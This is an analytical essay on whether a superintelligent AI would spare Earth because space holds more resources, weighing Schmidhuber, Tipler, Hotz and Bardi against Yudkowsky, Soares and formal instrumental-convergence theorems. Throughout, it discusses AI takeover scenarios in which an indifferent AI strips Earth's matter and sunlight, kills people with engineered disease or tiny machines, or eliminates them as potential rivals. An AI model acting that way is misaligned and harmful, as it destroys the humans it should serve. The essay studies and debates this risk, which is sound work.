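# Would a superintelligence leave Earth alone because space has more resources?

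## The argument and the people who make it

The leaving argument is the claim that a superintelligence would leave Earth and its people alone because space has far more resources. A superintelligence is an AI that far exceeds the best humans at almost every intellectual task. A physicist, a well-known AI researcher, several programmers and many people on social media have made the argument, usually in reply to the forecast that a superintelligence would kill everyone.

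The writers Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares give that forecast in *So there's at least a chance of AI keeping us alive?*, a page of the online supplement to their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They write that the most likely result of a rush to build smarter-than-human AI is that the AI "consumes the Earth for resources in ..." and wipes out humanity along the way. The AI would not need to hate people to do this. On the podcast Clearer Thinking, Soares said that if AIs care nothing for people and put the world's resources to their own uses, "we tend to die as a side effect". Supporters of the leaving argument can accept that the AI would not care about people, but they deny that it would want the Earth.

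A misaligned AI has goals that conflict with what its makers intended. An indifferent AI gives human survival no weight. The leaving argument matters most for an indifferent AI, because the amount of resources in space would not change how an AI treated people if it valued them or wanted them dead. A maximizer is an agent that always prefers more of what it values, while a satisficer stops once an outcome is good enough by its own standard. A Dyson swarm is a cloud of collectors around the Sun that captures most or all of its light.

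People who make the argument tend to do so in a sentence or two, on a stage or in a post, and leave most of the steps out. With the steps put back, it runs like this:

1. Nearly all usable matter and energy is off Earth.
2. A superintelligence could reach it.
3. An agent does not bother with a negligible share of what it could have.
4. The superintelligence's departure would do Earth no harm.

Therefore a superintelligence would leave humans alone.

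Hardly anyone disputes premises 1 and 2. Yudkowsky, the argument's best-known critic, takes it for granted that a superintelligence could surround the Sun with collectors. The disagreement is over premises 3 and 4, and over the unlisted assumption that an AI and humanity could only come into conflict over resources. An AI might also want people out of the way because they could build a rival superintelligence, and the resources in the asteroid belt would not change that motive.

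Supporters also give different reasons for the conclusion. Some think Earth is not worth the trouble. Others think machines are better suited to space than to Earth, or that machines and humans would not compete because they need different things. The same speaker often switches between these reasons within a few minutes, but they rest on different premises, so an objection that refutes one may not apply to another.

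### Earth is not worth the trouble

The simplest version comes from effective accelerationists, or "e/accs", a loose movement of technologists who want AI to advance as fast as possible. Yudkowsky summed up their claim in a Twitter thread that MIRI (2024), the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which he co-founded, put on its blog on 23 September 2024: since the solar system is big, "Earth will be left alone by superintelligences". The accelerationist who wrote the post that prompted the thread rejected outright the possibility of giving an AI good intentions, and relied on the size of the solar system alone. This version is useful to examine because it does not also appeal to affection, trade or curiosity. It depends entirely on premise 3, that an agent passes over a negligible share. Yudkowsky attacked that premise with a comparison to a billionaire, who does not hand out small sums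 merely because they are small.

George Hotz, a programmer known for unlocking the iPhone as a teenager and later founding a self-driving company, made a more complicated version of the argument. He debated Yudkowsky on YouTube for about ninety minutes on 15 August 2023, with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel as moderator. Half an hour in, Yudkowsky explained how an AI might find a use for the atoms in human bodies. Hotz answered that he would fight back, with other people and with AIs of his own, and that an AI looking for matter would go after something easier, such as Jupiter.

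That reply changes premise 3, which in the accelerationist version is that Earth is too small to matter. Hotz adds that Earth is defended, so the difficulty of taking it counts against the gain. But comparing targets only settles which one the AIs would take first, as Hotz more or less conceded. He said that once they had built a Dyson sphere (the solid-shell version of the swarm) and used up the other planets, they might come back for humans, but he saw no reason to worry until then. When Patel later asked why the AIs would not kill people at that point, Hotz said that it would all happen slowly and that later generations could deal with it. Yudkowsky objected that exponential growth does not work that way.

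Hotz is therefore offering a postponement, and its length depends on how fast machines multiply. His blog post the next day, *Yesterday I debated Eliezer Yudkowsky* (geohot, 2023), predicted that the rise of thinking machines would be "slow and predictable". He put the computing power of all the world's machines at 2 zettaflops (a zettaflop is a billion trillion operations per second) and that of all human brains at 160,000, a gap of about sixteen doublings. At one doubling every four years, his figure for the growth of the world's computing power, machines would need some sixty-four years to draw level. At one doubling a year, they would need sixteen. He also considered an economy that doubles every two years and found the prospect "awesome". Someone who shares his view of the pace can share his calm, at least on their own behalf, but the thought that machines would use Jupiter before Earth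 offers very little reassurance to anyone who expects doublings every few months.

Jürgen Schmidhuber has made the resource claim more often than anyone else. He is a German computer scientist whose laboratories developed the long short-term memory, a kind of neural network that phones used for years to recognise speech. He now works at King Abdullah University of Science and Technology in Saudi Arabia, according to Der Spiegel (2026). The best-known wording comes from his keynote in June 2017 at the AI for Good Global Summit, a United Nations conference. TelecomTV's *Moonshot* (2017) reported on 8 June that he told the audience AIs would come to see, as people already had, that space holds far more resources than "our thin film of biosphere". He pointed out that Earth receives less than a billionth of the Sun's light.

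Schmidhuber (2024) made nearly the same claim seven years later in *A Masterclass from the Pioneer of Artificial Intelligence*, a talk he gave for the Spanish bank BBVA on 21 November 2024. He said that AIs that set their own goals will go where most of the physical resources are, which is outer space and "not our little tiny biosphere", to build more and bigger AIs. He expected AI to stay centred on human needs in the near term and to expand into space later, where humans could not follow.

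Both talks are about where AIs will go. Neither contains an argument that they will leave the biosphere as they found it, so listeners who take comfort from the talks have to supply that step. A remark Schmidhuber made in 2017 even points the other way. After saying that nearly all sunlight misses Earth and escapes, he added, "It's not going to stay like that." To catch that light, machines must put collectors around the Sun, and Earth's supply of sunlight then depends on where the collectors go. Even a listener who accepts everything said about the thin film of biosphere therefore still needs premise 4.

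### Machines are better suited to space

A second argument is that robots are better suited to space than people are. People need air, water, warmth and shelter from radiation, and a robot can do without most of these. Schmidhuber made this argument most fully in Scientific American's *Falling Walls*, an essay he wrote in late 2017 ahead of a conference in Berlin. He wrote that space is "hostile to humans but friendly to appropriately designed robots", and that most AIs will be more interested in the opportunities there than in life on Earth. He predicted that self-copying robot factories will spread through the asteroid belt and beyond, filling the galaxy within a few hundred thousand years and the rest of the reachable universe (the galaxies a probe could still reach despite cosmic expansion) within billions of years.

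Schmidhuber's timetable has changed. In a talk at WIRED2016, covered in Futurism's *AI Will Colonize the Galaxy by the 2050s*, he predicted trillions of self-replicating factories in the asteroid belt by 2050 and a colonised galaxy a few million years later, about ten times as long as the figure he gave the following year. The asteroid belt prediction looks harder to meet than the galactic one. In the BBVA talk, he told a twelve-year-old questioner that no robot could do what a boy of that age does with a football. His most recent public statement on the theme was a lecture in Rovinj, Croatia, on 9 May 2026. According to Media Marketing's *While the world is discovering ChatGPT* (2026), he said there that AI dominates the digital world but "has not yet conquered the physical one", described machines that build and improve copies of themselves, and said that AI does not have to mean the end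 of humanity.

By his own account, then, the robots that would make space a comfortable home do not exist yet. Any AI built before them begins on Earth, with Earth's factories and power stations.

Frank Tipler, a mathematical physicist at Tulane University, had made the same argument two years earlier for Edge, a website that asked scientists and writers one question a year. The 2015 question was about machines that think. In *AI's Will Save Us All*, Tipler (2015) argued that intelligent life must leave Earth or die, because the Sun will one day engulf the planet. He said that no carbon-based animal can live anywhere else, but that AIs and human downloads, his term for people copied into computers, can. He concluded that machines and downloads will colonise space and that flesh-and-blood humans never will. People quote the line that follows: "AI's will leave the Earth, and never look back."

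He backed it with a comparison. Humans originated in the East African Rift Valley, he argued, but almost all of them left and no one wants to go back. The comparison gives him little support, because a population can learn to live in new places without losing interest in the old one. Millions of people live in the Rift Valley today, and in the nineteenth century Europeans, whose distant ancestors had left Africa, returned to take possession of most of the continent, including the Rift Valley.

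Tipler's essay is also the clearest evidence that AIs could leave Earth and still want a great deal of material. He says that AIs, not humans, will settle the Moon and Mars, and adds that they may "perhaps, take the planets apart". He does not explain why machines that dismantle planets for material would spare Earth. Instead, he argues that AIs will be peaceful. Citing the psychologist Steven Pinker, he says that violence declines as technological civilisation advances, because science depends on the free and peaceful exchange of ideas. He says AIs will come into being as individuals, without a tribe, and will have the scientist's peaceable attitude from the start, since without it they could not adapt to the extremes of space. He may be right, but he gives no evidence for this, and such an attitude would protect humans whether or not the AIs left Earth.

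At the end of the essay, Earth is still doomed, so every human who wants to go on living must eventually become a download, and the downloads will copy whatever they wish to keep of the biosphere into computers as well. This is how the AIs "save us all". Some readers cite Tipler for the view that machines would leave a living planet in peace, but he expected the living planet to end up as data, though only when the Sun makes this necessary.

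Suitability for space supports premise 2 most, because it strengthens the claim that a superintelligence could reach space into the claim that it would be at home there. The chemist Ugo Bardi has written an essay in a similar spirit. Suitability gives less support to premise 3. An agent that does well in vacuum may also do well in Nevada, and preferring the asteroid belt is no reason for it to give Nevada up. This version of the argument also needs premise 4 in full, because machines at home in space are best placed to rearrange the solar system around Earth. Schmidhuber wrote in a 2017 essay that they will "transform the solar system".

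### Machines and humans would not compete

The most reassuring version of the argument is that machines and people will want different things, so no conflict will arise. Tipler says in passing that humans are adapted to "a thin spherical shell of oxygen around a small planet", while AIs have the whole universe, so neither has reason to attack the other. In a 2017 interview, BCG's *Looking into the Future of Artificial Intelligence*, Schmidhuber was asked whether superintelligence might be dangerous. He replied that most beings, from politicians to frogs, are interested mainly in others like themselves, because those are the ones they can work with or compete against. Superintelligent AIs, he said, will likewise be interested in one another and not much in humans. He added that people are cleverer than ants but don't set out to kill them, and that all the ants on the planet still weigh about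 as much as all the people.

If this were right, premise 3 would be unnecessary. An AI with no use for anything on Earth gives up nothing by leaving it alone, however large or small Earth's share of resources is. But people kill ants in great numbers without taking any interest in them, whenever a building site or a ploughed field covers a nest. Ants as a group survive because there are a great many of them, spread over land that people have mostly not built on, whereas humanity has only one planet. An AI's lack of interest would protect humanity only if the AI's projects stayed clear of Earth, so the argument still depends on premise 4.

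Machines do not need oxygen, but their needs still overlap with those of humans. They run on energy and are made of matter, and the sun is the largest source of energy for both machines and humans. Schmidhuber assumes this in his remark about the sunlight that now goes to waste.

Schmidhuber had earlier described relations between AIs and people in much less reassuring terms. In 2011 a member of the forum LessWrong asked AI researchers how they rated the dangers of AI. *Q&A with Jürgen Schmidhuber on risks from AI* (XiXiDu, 2011), published on 15 June, contains his answers. Asked how likely badly made AI was to wipe out humanity, he wrote, "Low for the next few months". He thought it hopeless to try to ensure that all AIs would be friendly. Once a workable recipe was public, many users would give their AIs many different goals, "often at least partially conflicting with those of humans".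 Physics and the supply of resources would then determine which of these AIs multiplied, and the survivors would define in hindsight which values were good.

One can reconcile this with the ants. The 2017 essay keeps the crowd of AIs with conflicting goals and the fierce competition among them, and moves the contest into space. But competition makes the reassurance weaker. Among many rivals, one that passes up usable matter hands an advantage to one that does not. Schmidhuber's own wording is that "most" AIs will prefer space, which leaves some that will not, and a few powerful ones would be enough to do damage. (He has said elsewhere that AIs which stay away from the main resources will not have an impact.)

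In recent years he has added a different reason for reassurance, which is that AIs would be curious about us. At the BBVA event he predicted that AI scientists would be "super interested" in how they emerged from human civilisation. He went further in an interview with the podcaster Tim Scarfe, which getAbstract's *Jürgen Schmidhuber* (2025) dates to 16 January 2025. There he said that superintelligent AIs would find their origins fascinating and would want to protect life, though other AIs and the expansion into space would occupy them more. Relying even partly on this curiosity is hard to reconcile with his 2017 comparison to ants, in which people were safe because AIs would hardly notice them. It also differs from the leaving argument, because an AI that wants to protect life will spare Earth even if the asteroid belt is empty. Abundant resources in space only reduce what it gives up by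 doing so. The interest may not last, since Schmidhuber allowed in the *Falling Walls* essay that some AIs would remain fascinated with life "at least as long as they don't fully understand it".

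## How small Earth's share is, and whether that is a reason to leave it

Schmidhuber's claim that Earth receives less than a billionth of the Sun's light is correct, and checking it takes only two lengths. The Sun shines equally in all directions. By the time its light has travelled the distance d to Earth, it has spread over a sphere with an area of 4πd². Earth has a radius R and blocks a disc of that light with an area of πR². Dividing the disc by the sphere gives Earth's share:

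πR² ÷ 4πd² = (R/2d)²

Earth intercepts about one part in 2.2 billion of the Sun's light. This fraction is (R/2d)², where R is Earth's radius (6,378 kilometres) and d is its average distance from the Sun (149.6 million kilometres).

A tiny share of the Sun's light is still a great deal of power. NASA's *Basic Facts about the Sun* gives the Sun's output as 3.83 × 10³³ ergs per second, which is about 383 trillion trillion watts. Earth receives roughly 174,000 terawatts of that, almost nine thousand times the 20 or so terawatts that the human economy uses.

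### Earth's share of matter

Earth makes up about 1/447 of the mass of the eight planets, but a far smaller share of the solar system, because the Sun has the mass of 333,000 Earths, according to NASA.

| Total | Earth's share |
|---|---|
| Sunlight | 1 part in 2.2 billion |
| Mass of the Sun and planets | 1 part in 333,000 (3 millionths) |
| Mass of the eight planets | 1 part in 447 (0.2%) |
| Mass of Mercury, Venus, Earth and Mars | about half |

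Earth's share grows so quickly down the table because most of the solar system's matter is gas. Hydrogen and helium make up about 97 percent of the Sun. The Sun's heavier elements outweigh Earth thousands of times over, but they are mixed into gas that is hotter than 5,000 degrees even at the surface. Jupiter and Saturn hold over 90 percent of the mass of the planets, and they too are mostly hydrogen and helium. An AI that ran on nuclear fusion might value Jupiter's hydrogen highly. For one that wanted silicon, iron and aluminium for machines, Jupiter would be a poor source, and lifting a kilogram out of its gravity would take about 28 times as much energy as lifting one out of Earth's.

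Most of the rock and metal that machines could mine without first dealing with a star or a giant planet is on the four inner planets, and Earth has about half of the total. Most of the other half is on Venus, where the surface is 464°C and the air pressure is 92 times Earth's. Excluding Venus, Earth has about 85 percent of the total, even counting the Moon.

The asteroid belt, where Schmidhuber expects the robot factories to multiply, contains very little material compared with Earth. Pitjeva and Pitjev (2018), in *Masses of the Main Asteroid Belt and the Kuiper Belt*, estimated its mass from its pull on the planets, using more than 800,000 measurements of the positions of planets and spacecraft. They found that the whole belt has about 1/2,500 of Earth's mass. Spread evenly over Earth's surface, it would form a layer of rock less than two kilometres deep. The Kuiper belt, a ring of icy bodies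 beyond Neptune, is almost fifty times heavier but still has only about 2 percent of Earth's mass. All the asteroids in the solar system together have less mass than the Moon, according to NASA's *Asteroid Facts*.

These figures don't prove that an AI would need Earth's rock. The Moon alone has about thirty times the mass of the asteroid belt, and lifting a kilogram off it takes about a twentieth of the energy needed on Earth. An AI with modest plans could get everything it needed there. But the premise that nearly all usable matter and energy is off Earth holds for sunlight, and for matter if hydrogen counts, but not for easily worked rock. An AI that wanted as much of that rock as it could get would give up a large part of the supply by leaving Earth alone.

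### Taking both

The argument that a superintelligence would leave Earth alone is strongest for sunlight, because Earth receives only a tiny share of it. Critics reply that an AI could go to space without giving up Earth, because it can run machines in many places at once. In *But why would the AI kill us?*, Soares (2023) imagined a reader asking why an AI would not just mine asteroids, given how little of the universe's energy is on Earth. He answered that the AI does not have to choose between the Sun and the biosphere, because "it can just harvest both". In his view, the relevant comparison is between the energy in the biosphere and the energy needed to extract it.

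His reply amounts to a rule that an agent that can use more of a resource will take any portion worth more than the resources used to get it, whatever its share of the total. Suppose an AI can get a million units of resources in space, and Earth holds one more unit, which uses a tenth of a unit to collect. The AI ends up with 1,000,000 units if it takes only what is in space, and 1,000,000.9 if it takes Earth as well. Earth's share of the total, about a millionth, doesn't affect the decision. If space held a trillion units, taking Earth would still leave the AI 0.9 units better off.

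Companies behave the same way. An oil company with huge fields in one country will still drill a small field in another if it would make a profit. It might leave the small field alone if drilling lost money, or if its engineers could make the company more money elsewhere, but the size of its other fields is not in itself a reason to do so.

Yudkowsky and Soares took up the same question in their 2025 book. *Its Favorite Things*, the online companion to chapter 5 of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, lists "It's a big universe. Why wouldn't AI just leave us alone?" among the questions that the chapter answers. Another page of the online supplement, *Wouldn't AI only care about the digital realm?*, points out that humans did not evolve any special interest in what lies a hundred metres underground, but dig enormous pit mines because they want things made of metal. An AI could likewise have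 no interest in the physical world for its own sake and still use matter and energy to build computers, cool them, and launch probes to collect more resources. *Why did you write the ending in the way that you did?* says that the story in the book ends with an AI expanding into the far reaches of the universe. Yudkowsky and Soares therefore agree with Schmidhuber and Tipler that machines will go to space, but disagree with them about what will happen to Earth.

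### A mathematical version of the reply

Benson-Tilsen and Soares turned the reply into a set of theorems in *Formalizing Convergent Instrumental Goals* (2016), and named Tipler among the people they were answering. A convergent instrumental goal is something useful for almost any final goal, as money is for most people.

The model divides the universe into regions, each with various possible states. At every step the agent chooses an action for each region. Some actions need resources, and some produce them. The agent scores each region's final state, adds up the scores, and picks the plan with the highest total. The agent is indifferent to a region if that region gets the same score whatever happens there, which is a precise way to describe an AI that gives human survival no weight.

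The paper calls a plan for a region a "cheap lunch" if it may need resources to get started but uses none of them up, and produces some new ones along the way. The authors give the example of building solar panels, which cost energy at first and later pay it back. They then prove three results about a region to which the agent is indifferent, or nearly so:

- If a cheap lunch there needs only resources that the agent's best plan for everywhere else leaves spare, at least one of the best overall plans takes resources from the region.
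- If the extra resources also let the agent do better elsewhere than it could have done without them, every best plan takes resources from the region.
- The second result still holds if the agent cares a little about the region, provided that the gain elsewhere is greater than the most it could lose by changing the region.

These conditions concern whether the agent still has a use for more resources, and none of them refers to the size of the other regions. The paper illustrates this with a toy universe in which every region is a string of ones and zeros. The agent wants as many ones as possible in the regions it cares about. It gains a unit of energy by burning a digit and spends a unit to flip one. If it is indifferent to one region, it burns all the digits there, or all but one, as long as the other regions started with at least as many zeros as that region has digits. Adding space to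 this universe gives the agent more zeros to flip, so it has more use for the energy in the region it does not care about.

*Formalizing Convergent Instrumental Goals* concludes that larger supplies elsewhere are not enough reason to expect an indifferent AI to leave Earth alone. Anyone who expects this has to argue that stripping Earth would use more resources than it yielded, which the paper calls implausible because humans already get a surplus from Earth's resources. MIRI's 2015 blog post announcing the paper similarly says that highly capable agents nearly always try to extract resources from regions they are indifferent to, provided that the resources are worth more than those used to extract them.

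To show that Earth has something worth taking, the paper estimates that each square metre of land receives about 10 million joules of sunlight a day and holds about 100 million joules of chemical energy in living matter. Burning everything alive on land would therefore yield about as much energy as ten days of sunshine on the same land. That would be a useful one-time gain for an AI still confined to Earth, but almost nothing for one that had already surrounded the Sun with collectors, because the Sun gives off that much energy in about forty millionths of a second. Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher who replied to Soares's post, called the gain from burning the biosphere "a rounding error" compared with what an AI would give up to keep Earth habitable while industry grew at full speed.

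The theorems have limits, most of them acknowledged in the paper. They assume an agent that always finds the best plan, which no real system can do, and that stands outside the world it acts on. They also model rivals only crudely. Thorstad's *What power seeking theorems do not show* criticizes attempts to prove that AIs will seek power, and includes this paper among them. The proofs show what a maximizer would do, but they don't establish whether a real superintelligence would be one. The third result also allows that an agent that cares only slightly about Earth may decide against taking it, if the gain from doing so is small enough.

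### When an agent would leave Earth alone

The rule has two important exceptions. The first is when an AI would lose more by taking Earth than it would gain. If people can defend themselves well enough to raise the AI's losses in the example from a tenth of a unit to one and a half units, attacking leaves it half a unit worse off. This is the sound part of Hotz's claim that an AI would pick an easier target than a planet full of people who fight back.

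One commenter in the LessWrong discussion of Yudkowsky's 2024 thread developed this exception, arguing that killing people for their atoms has drawbacks beyond the technical work. The victims would resist, laws and norms would be obstacles, and other agents, including other AIs, might stop trusting whoever did it. The commenter added that ordinary raw material is an almost perfect substitute for the atoms in a human body, so even small drawbacks might outweigh the benefit. Others replied that a superintelligence could use an engineered disease or microscopic machines to kill everyone before anybody could respond, which would leave almost no drawbacks. The commenter answered that the world would have adapted to earlier technologies by then and would have better defences. This disagreement is about how much stronger than humanity the AI would be, and the resources in the asteroid belt have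 little bearing on it.

The size of space can matter, though, if attacking Earth puts the AI's other holdings at risk. Suppose an attack carries a one-in-a-million chance of losing the million units in space. The average loss from that risk is one unit, which turns a gain of 0.9 into a loss of 0.1. The more an AI has elsewhere, the more it stands to lose from a fight. This is a better argument for restraint than the claim that Earth is too small to notice, but the same reasoning can also favor attacking. If people left alone might build a rival superintelligence, sparing them also puts the million units at risk, and the AI would have to weigh the two risks.

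The second exception applies when machines are scarce. Suppose an AI has a single machine, which can collect three units a year from an asteroid or 0.9 units a year on Earth. It will send the machine to the asteroid, even though working on Earth would also yield a net gain, because a year on Earth would mean giving up three units from the asteroid. Benson-Tilsen and Soares built this exception into their theorems by requiring that a "cheap lunch" use only resources that the agent's other plans leave spare. An AI with every machine busy on something more rewarding would ignore Earth for the time being.

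How long the shortage lasts depends on how fast machines can build more machines. If each machine can work one unit of resources, covering the million units in the example takes a million machines. A single machine that copies itself can become a million in twenty doublings, so the shortage lasts about twenty years if the number of machines doubles every year, and less than two years if it doubles every month.

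The real solar system is larger, but the number of doublings needed grows slowly with size. Going from the roughly 20 terawatts of today's economy to the Sun's whole output would take about 44 doublings. That is 88 years, only about one human lifetime, at the two-year doubling that Hotz called awesome, and less than four years at one doubling a month. Travel, construction and shortages of particular materials could make it slower.

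Even if space never runs out, machines that keep doubling will eventually run short of better places to go. Probes cannot travel faster than light, so the volume of space they can reach grows at most with the cube of the time since they left, and repeated doubling eventually overtakes any cube. The machines already built will then outnumber the new places they can reach, and for some of them the best resources available will be in places their makers passed over. If the AI is built on Earth, the abundance of resources in space may not protect Earth even at the start, because the resources closest to the AI's first machines are on Earth.

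### Bernard Arnault's $77

Yudkowsky made the point about small shares with a comparison instead of a theorem. *The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth a little sunlight*, his 2024 thread, imagines a superintelligence building a shell of collectors around the Sun and asks what it would lose by leaving a hole for Earth's light. He put Earth's share at 4.54 parts in 10 billion, the same figure that the two lengths give. He then applied that share to the fortune of Bernard Arnault, the French luxury-goods billionaire, which he put at $170 billion. The result is $77.18. Asking a superintelligence to leave the hole is like asking Arnault for $77.18, Yudkowsky wrote, and Arnault would say no. (The thread also argues that humanity could not buy the sunlight by trading with the AI.)

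Readers objected that rich people do give money away. One commenter in the LessWrong discussion pointed out that Arnault has given tens of millions of dollars to charity, so a person who expected him to spare something for the less fortunate would have been right. The commenter agreed that this proves nothing about superintelligences, but thought an example should illustrate the claim it is used for. Another reader put Arnault's total giving at about $100 million. That is about 0.06 percent of his $170 billion, more than a million times Earth's share of the Sun's light.

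Yudkowsky had anticipated this objection. According to another commenter, an earlier version of the comparison used Bill Gates and said outright that Gates gives to charity, but for his own purposes and not to whoever happens to ask. Readers got stuck on Gates's generosity, so Yudkowsky switched to Arnault. In the final version, he wrote that Arnault could certainly spend $77 on an expensive cookie if he wanted to, but that this depends almost entirely on his wanting to and very little on his $170 billion. A person with much less money could also spend $77 on a Lego set if they wanted one. Even if Arnault spent his fortune at random, $77 at a time, he would run out before he had paid for three billion things. There are far more things than that he could have paid for, so he would probably never pay for any given one.

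He meant the comparison to answer only the claim that superintelligences will leave humanity alone because the solar system is large, even if nobody has managed to give them good intentions. It does not show that Arnault has never done any good, or that a superintelligence could not care about people. He added that an AI that did care would hardly need a large solar system. A human body runs on about 100 watts, so eight billion people need about 800 gigawatts. That is about five millionths of the sunlight that falls on Earth, though growing food for them would take a good deal more.

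A better objection is that everyone on Earth could ask Arnault for $77, whereas humanity would be asking for only one Earth. Giving everyone $77 would cost him more than $600 billion, several times what he has. He may turn down a stranger because he can't say yes to all of them, so his refusal does not show that he would let something valuable die to save $77. One commenter thought he would probably pay $77 to prevent the extinction of a harmless alien species.

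In reply, another commenter imagined how a much later AI called GPT-100 would answer. It has countless predecessors, all with some claim on its generosity, and it sees no reason to put humans first. It also asks how much land humans set aside for the species they drove extinct. A third commenter objected that humans have a special claim because they built the first AIs. These are all reasonable arguments about what the AI would care about. The critic who expects Arnault to save the aliens assumes that he wants them to live, but an indifferent AI has no such preference about people.

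Humanity would be asking to keep something it already has, which most people find easier to grant than a gift. That would matter to an indifferent AI only if humanity's possession of Earth made it harder to take. In Yudkowsky's shell of solar collectors, the one that would shade Earth takes about as many resources to build as any other of the same size and gathers as much light, so an AI with reason to build the others would have reason to build that one too.

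National parks come closer to what people hope for when they argue that a superintelligence would leave Earth alone. People have set aside land that they could have mined, logged or built on, and one commenter suggested that Earth's share of the planets' mass is probably no larger than the parks' share of Earth's land. Earth's share is 0.2 percent, which is likely a good deal smaller than the parks' share. But people made the parks because they enjoy them or value what lives there, not just because the rest of the country is large, and they often chose land that was of little use for anything else.

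Yudkowsky is right that the size of the solar system cannot give an AI a motive to spare Earth, but it does affect how strong that motive has to be. Arnault might refuse to spend $77 million on something he cares about only slightly and still pay $77 for it. Similarly, an AI that cared slightly about human survival might leave a hole in its shell around the sun, because Earth's sunlight is only one part in 2.2 billion of the total. If it didn't care at all, it would not give up even that much to keep humans alive.

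## Whether machines would be better off in space

An AI would need no motive to spare Earth if Earth were a poor place for machines. Schmidhuber and Tipler both claim that machines are better suited to space than people are, but neither explains why machines would not want Earth too. Bardi tries to explain this in *The Limits to AIs*, an essay he wrote with the AI model Claude.

### A treeline for machines

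In 1934 the Soviet biologist Georgii Gause put two species of Paramecium, a single-celled pond creature, in a flask with one food supply, and one of the two died out. This illustrates competitive exclusion, the principle that two species cannot live together indefinitely if the same resource limits both. It requires no intent, only that things multiply with small differences and that some versions last longer than others. Bardi thinks AI models meet these conditions, because developers copy the designs that work well and drop the rest.

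In Bardi's view, AIs and humans would both need sunlight. AIs would collect it with solar panels, people collect it with crops, and both take up land. He expects the AIs to win, so that humans "risk being paneled out". In the extreme case, panels cover the whole planet and nothing alive survives. Tipler and Schmidhuber thought that machines and humans would not compete because they need different things. Bardi assumes that they would compete, but still reaches a hopeful conclusion.

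He draws an analogy with mountains. Trees usually outcompete grass by shading it, but above a certain altitude the cold stops trees from moving nutrients between their roots and leaves, so grass grows there without them. Solar panels also do poorly in some places, such as rainforests, monsoon belts and latitudes above about 60 degrees. They do best in deserts like the Sahara and the Atacama, where few people have ever lived. He estimates that 30 to 40 percent of ice-free land is bad for panels and decent for people. He admits that AIs could cover that land as well, but panels and data centres need minerals, and he expects AIs to use their limited supply where the sun is strongest.

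A solar panel in space at Earth's distance from the Sun receives 1,360 watts per square metre, with no night or clouds, while the best sites on the ground average about 200. Bardi imagines a ring of satellites in polar orbit, each with its own panels and its own AI. The minerals for them could come from the Moon, whose soil is rich in silicon and aluminium, or from Mars and the asteroids, all of which have weaker gravity than Earth. He concludes that, on the whole, AIs would "leave the Earth's surface in peace" because they would not need it so much.

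Under that peace, AIs might still do a good deal of mining on Earth, where geological processes have concentrated metals into ores. They might keep solar farms here to power the mines, and hold the equatorial regions while leaving the temperate and polar ones to humans. They would take whatever ore people had not already dug up. The humans would be "mined out", recycling metal from the ruins of the previous civilisation, fewer in number and possibly reduced to farming.

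Even in the most careful case for departure, therefore, AIs divide Earth with humans and take the ore and perhaps the best sunlight. Hundreds of millions of people live near the equator, in countries such as Indonesia, Kenya and the Democratic Republic of Congo, and the essay does not say where they would go. The border might also be somewhere else, since most of the deserts the essay recommends for panels are far from the equator.

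The comparison with trees also has a weakness, because trees cannot live above the treeline, whereas a solar panel still works in a cloudy country. Germany has more than 100 gigawatts of solar panels, and a panel there generates the energy used to produce it within about two years, then runs for another twenty or more. An AI that takes whatever is worth more than the effort of taking it would want cloudy land as well as deserts. As Bardi says, a shortage of minerals or machines would hold it back, but only until it had more of them. He also says that chimpanzees and bonobos survive in African forests because humans don't want to live there, but both species are endangered, largely because people hunt them and clear the forests for other purposes.

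A better example of what he has in mind is nineteenth-century New England, where farmers gave up much of the stony hill land once canals and railways had opened the Midwest, and the forest grew back. The old fields could still have grown grain. Farmers left partly because a family could work only one farm, and partly because Midwestern grain was so cheap that poor land no longer paid. So better land elsewhere can lead people to abandon land they could still use. An AI that can copy its machines would soon escape the limit on labor. Whether anything like the effect of cheap grain would apply to it depends on whether it could ever have enough of what it wants.

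Bardi has two further reasons for optimism that do not depend on where the sunlight is. AIs may find that living cells are the best source of some organic compounds, which would give them a reason to keep the climate stable. He also believes that superior minds tend towards mercy.

### Sunlight, rockets and repairs

His figures for sunlight give space an advantage of nearly seven to one, which he raises to ten or fifteen in practice. Forethought's *Will We Really Put Data Centers in Space?* (2026), a cost study by a research group that works on the consequences of advanced AI, puts it at three to five. The study's figure is lower because it compares the output of panels instead of the amount of sunlight. Makers rate panels under light of 1,000 watts per square metre. In the study's designs, a panel on the ground averages 28 to 32 percent of its rating over the year. In an orbit that follows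 the line between day and night, sunlight is 36 percent stronger than the light used for rating and shines on the panel about 95 percent of the time. Multiplying 1.36 by 0.95 and dividing by 0.32 gives an advantage of about four.

Steady light also removes the need for batteries. Forethought estimates that one kilowatt of continuous power from solar panels and batteries on Earth costs about $20,300 to set up, with batteries making up 69 percent of that. With a gas turbine for cloudy spells, the cost falls to about $5,600. The same kilowatt in orbit needs only about $1,200 of panels, but they weigh 17.6 kilograms, and launching them costs another $26,000 at the recent price of about $1,500 per kilogram. At $250 per kilogram, the total would be $5,600, about the same as solar and gas on Earth.

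Whether launch gets that cheap depends on Starship, SpaceX's largest rocket. Forethought puts its cost at about $475 per kilogram if SpaceX throws the rocket away after each flight, $93 if each one flies ten times and $51 if it flies twenty-five times. In early 2026 SpaceX had reflown the lower stage but not the upper one. The study then added up the whole cost of one gigawatt of computing over five years:

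| Site | Cost over five years |
|---|---|
| Earth, on the power grid | $37.6 billion |
| Earth, solar with gas backup | $36.8 billion |
| Earth, solar with batteries | $42.5 billion |
| Orbit, launch at $250 per kilogram | $48.2 billion |
| Orbit, launch at $100 per kilogram | $35.0 billion |
| Orbit, launch at $50 per kilogram | $30.3 billion |

Computers account for $25.6 billion of every total, which limits how much the choice of site can save. Even with launch at $50 per kilogram, orbit costs only about 18 percent less than the cheapest site on Earth. The comparison replaces the computers every five years in both places, which favours orbit because an owner on the ground could keep using old ones that still earned more than their electricity cost.

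Repair is one of the two hardest problems Forethought found with computing in orbit. A Meta cluster of 16,384 processors had 419 hardware failures in 54 days. Technicians can replace failed parts on the ground, but a chip that fails in orbit isn't replaced. At a failure rate of 9 percent a year, a satellite would lose 38 percent of its computing power in five years, while still carrying enough panels and radiators to run all its original chips. The other problem is communication. Training a large AI model requires thousands of chips to exchange data constantly, and the links between satellites are far too slow for that today. Answering users' questions is easier because each question can go to a single satellite.

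Radiation looks manageable in low orbits. Google tested one of its AI chips in a proton beam and found no permanent faults at 20 times the dose a shielded chip would receive in five years at 550 kilometres. However, memory irregularities began at less than three times the five-year dose. Forethought expects chips orbiting between 800 and 1,000 kilometres to start deteriorating within a year or two.

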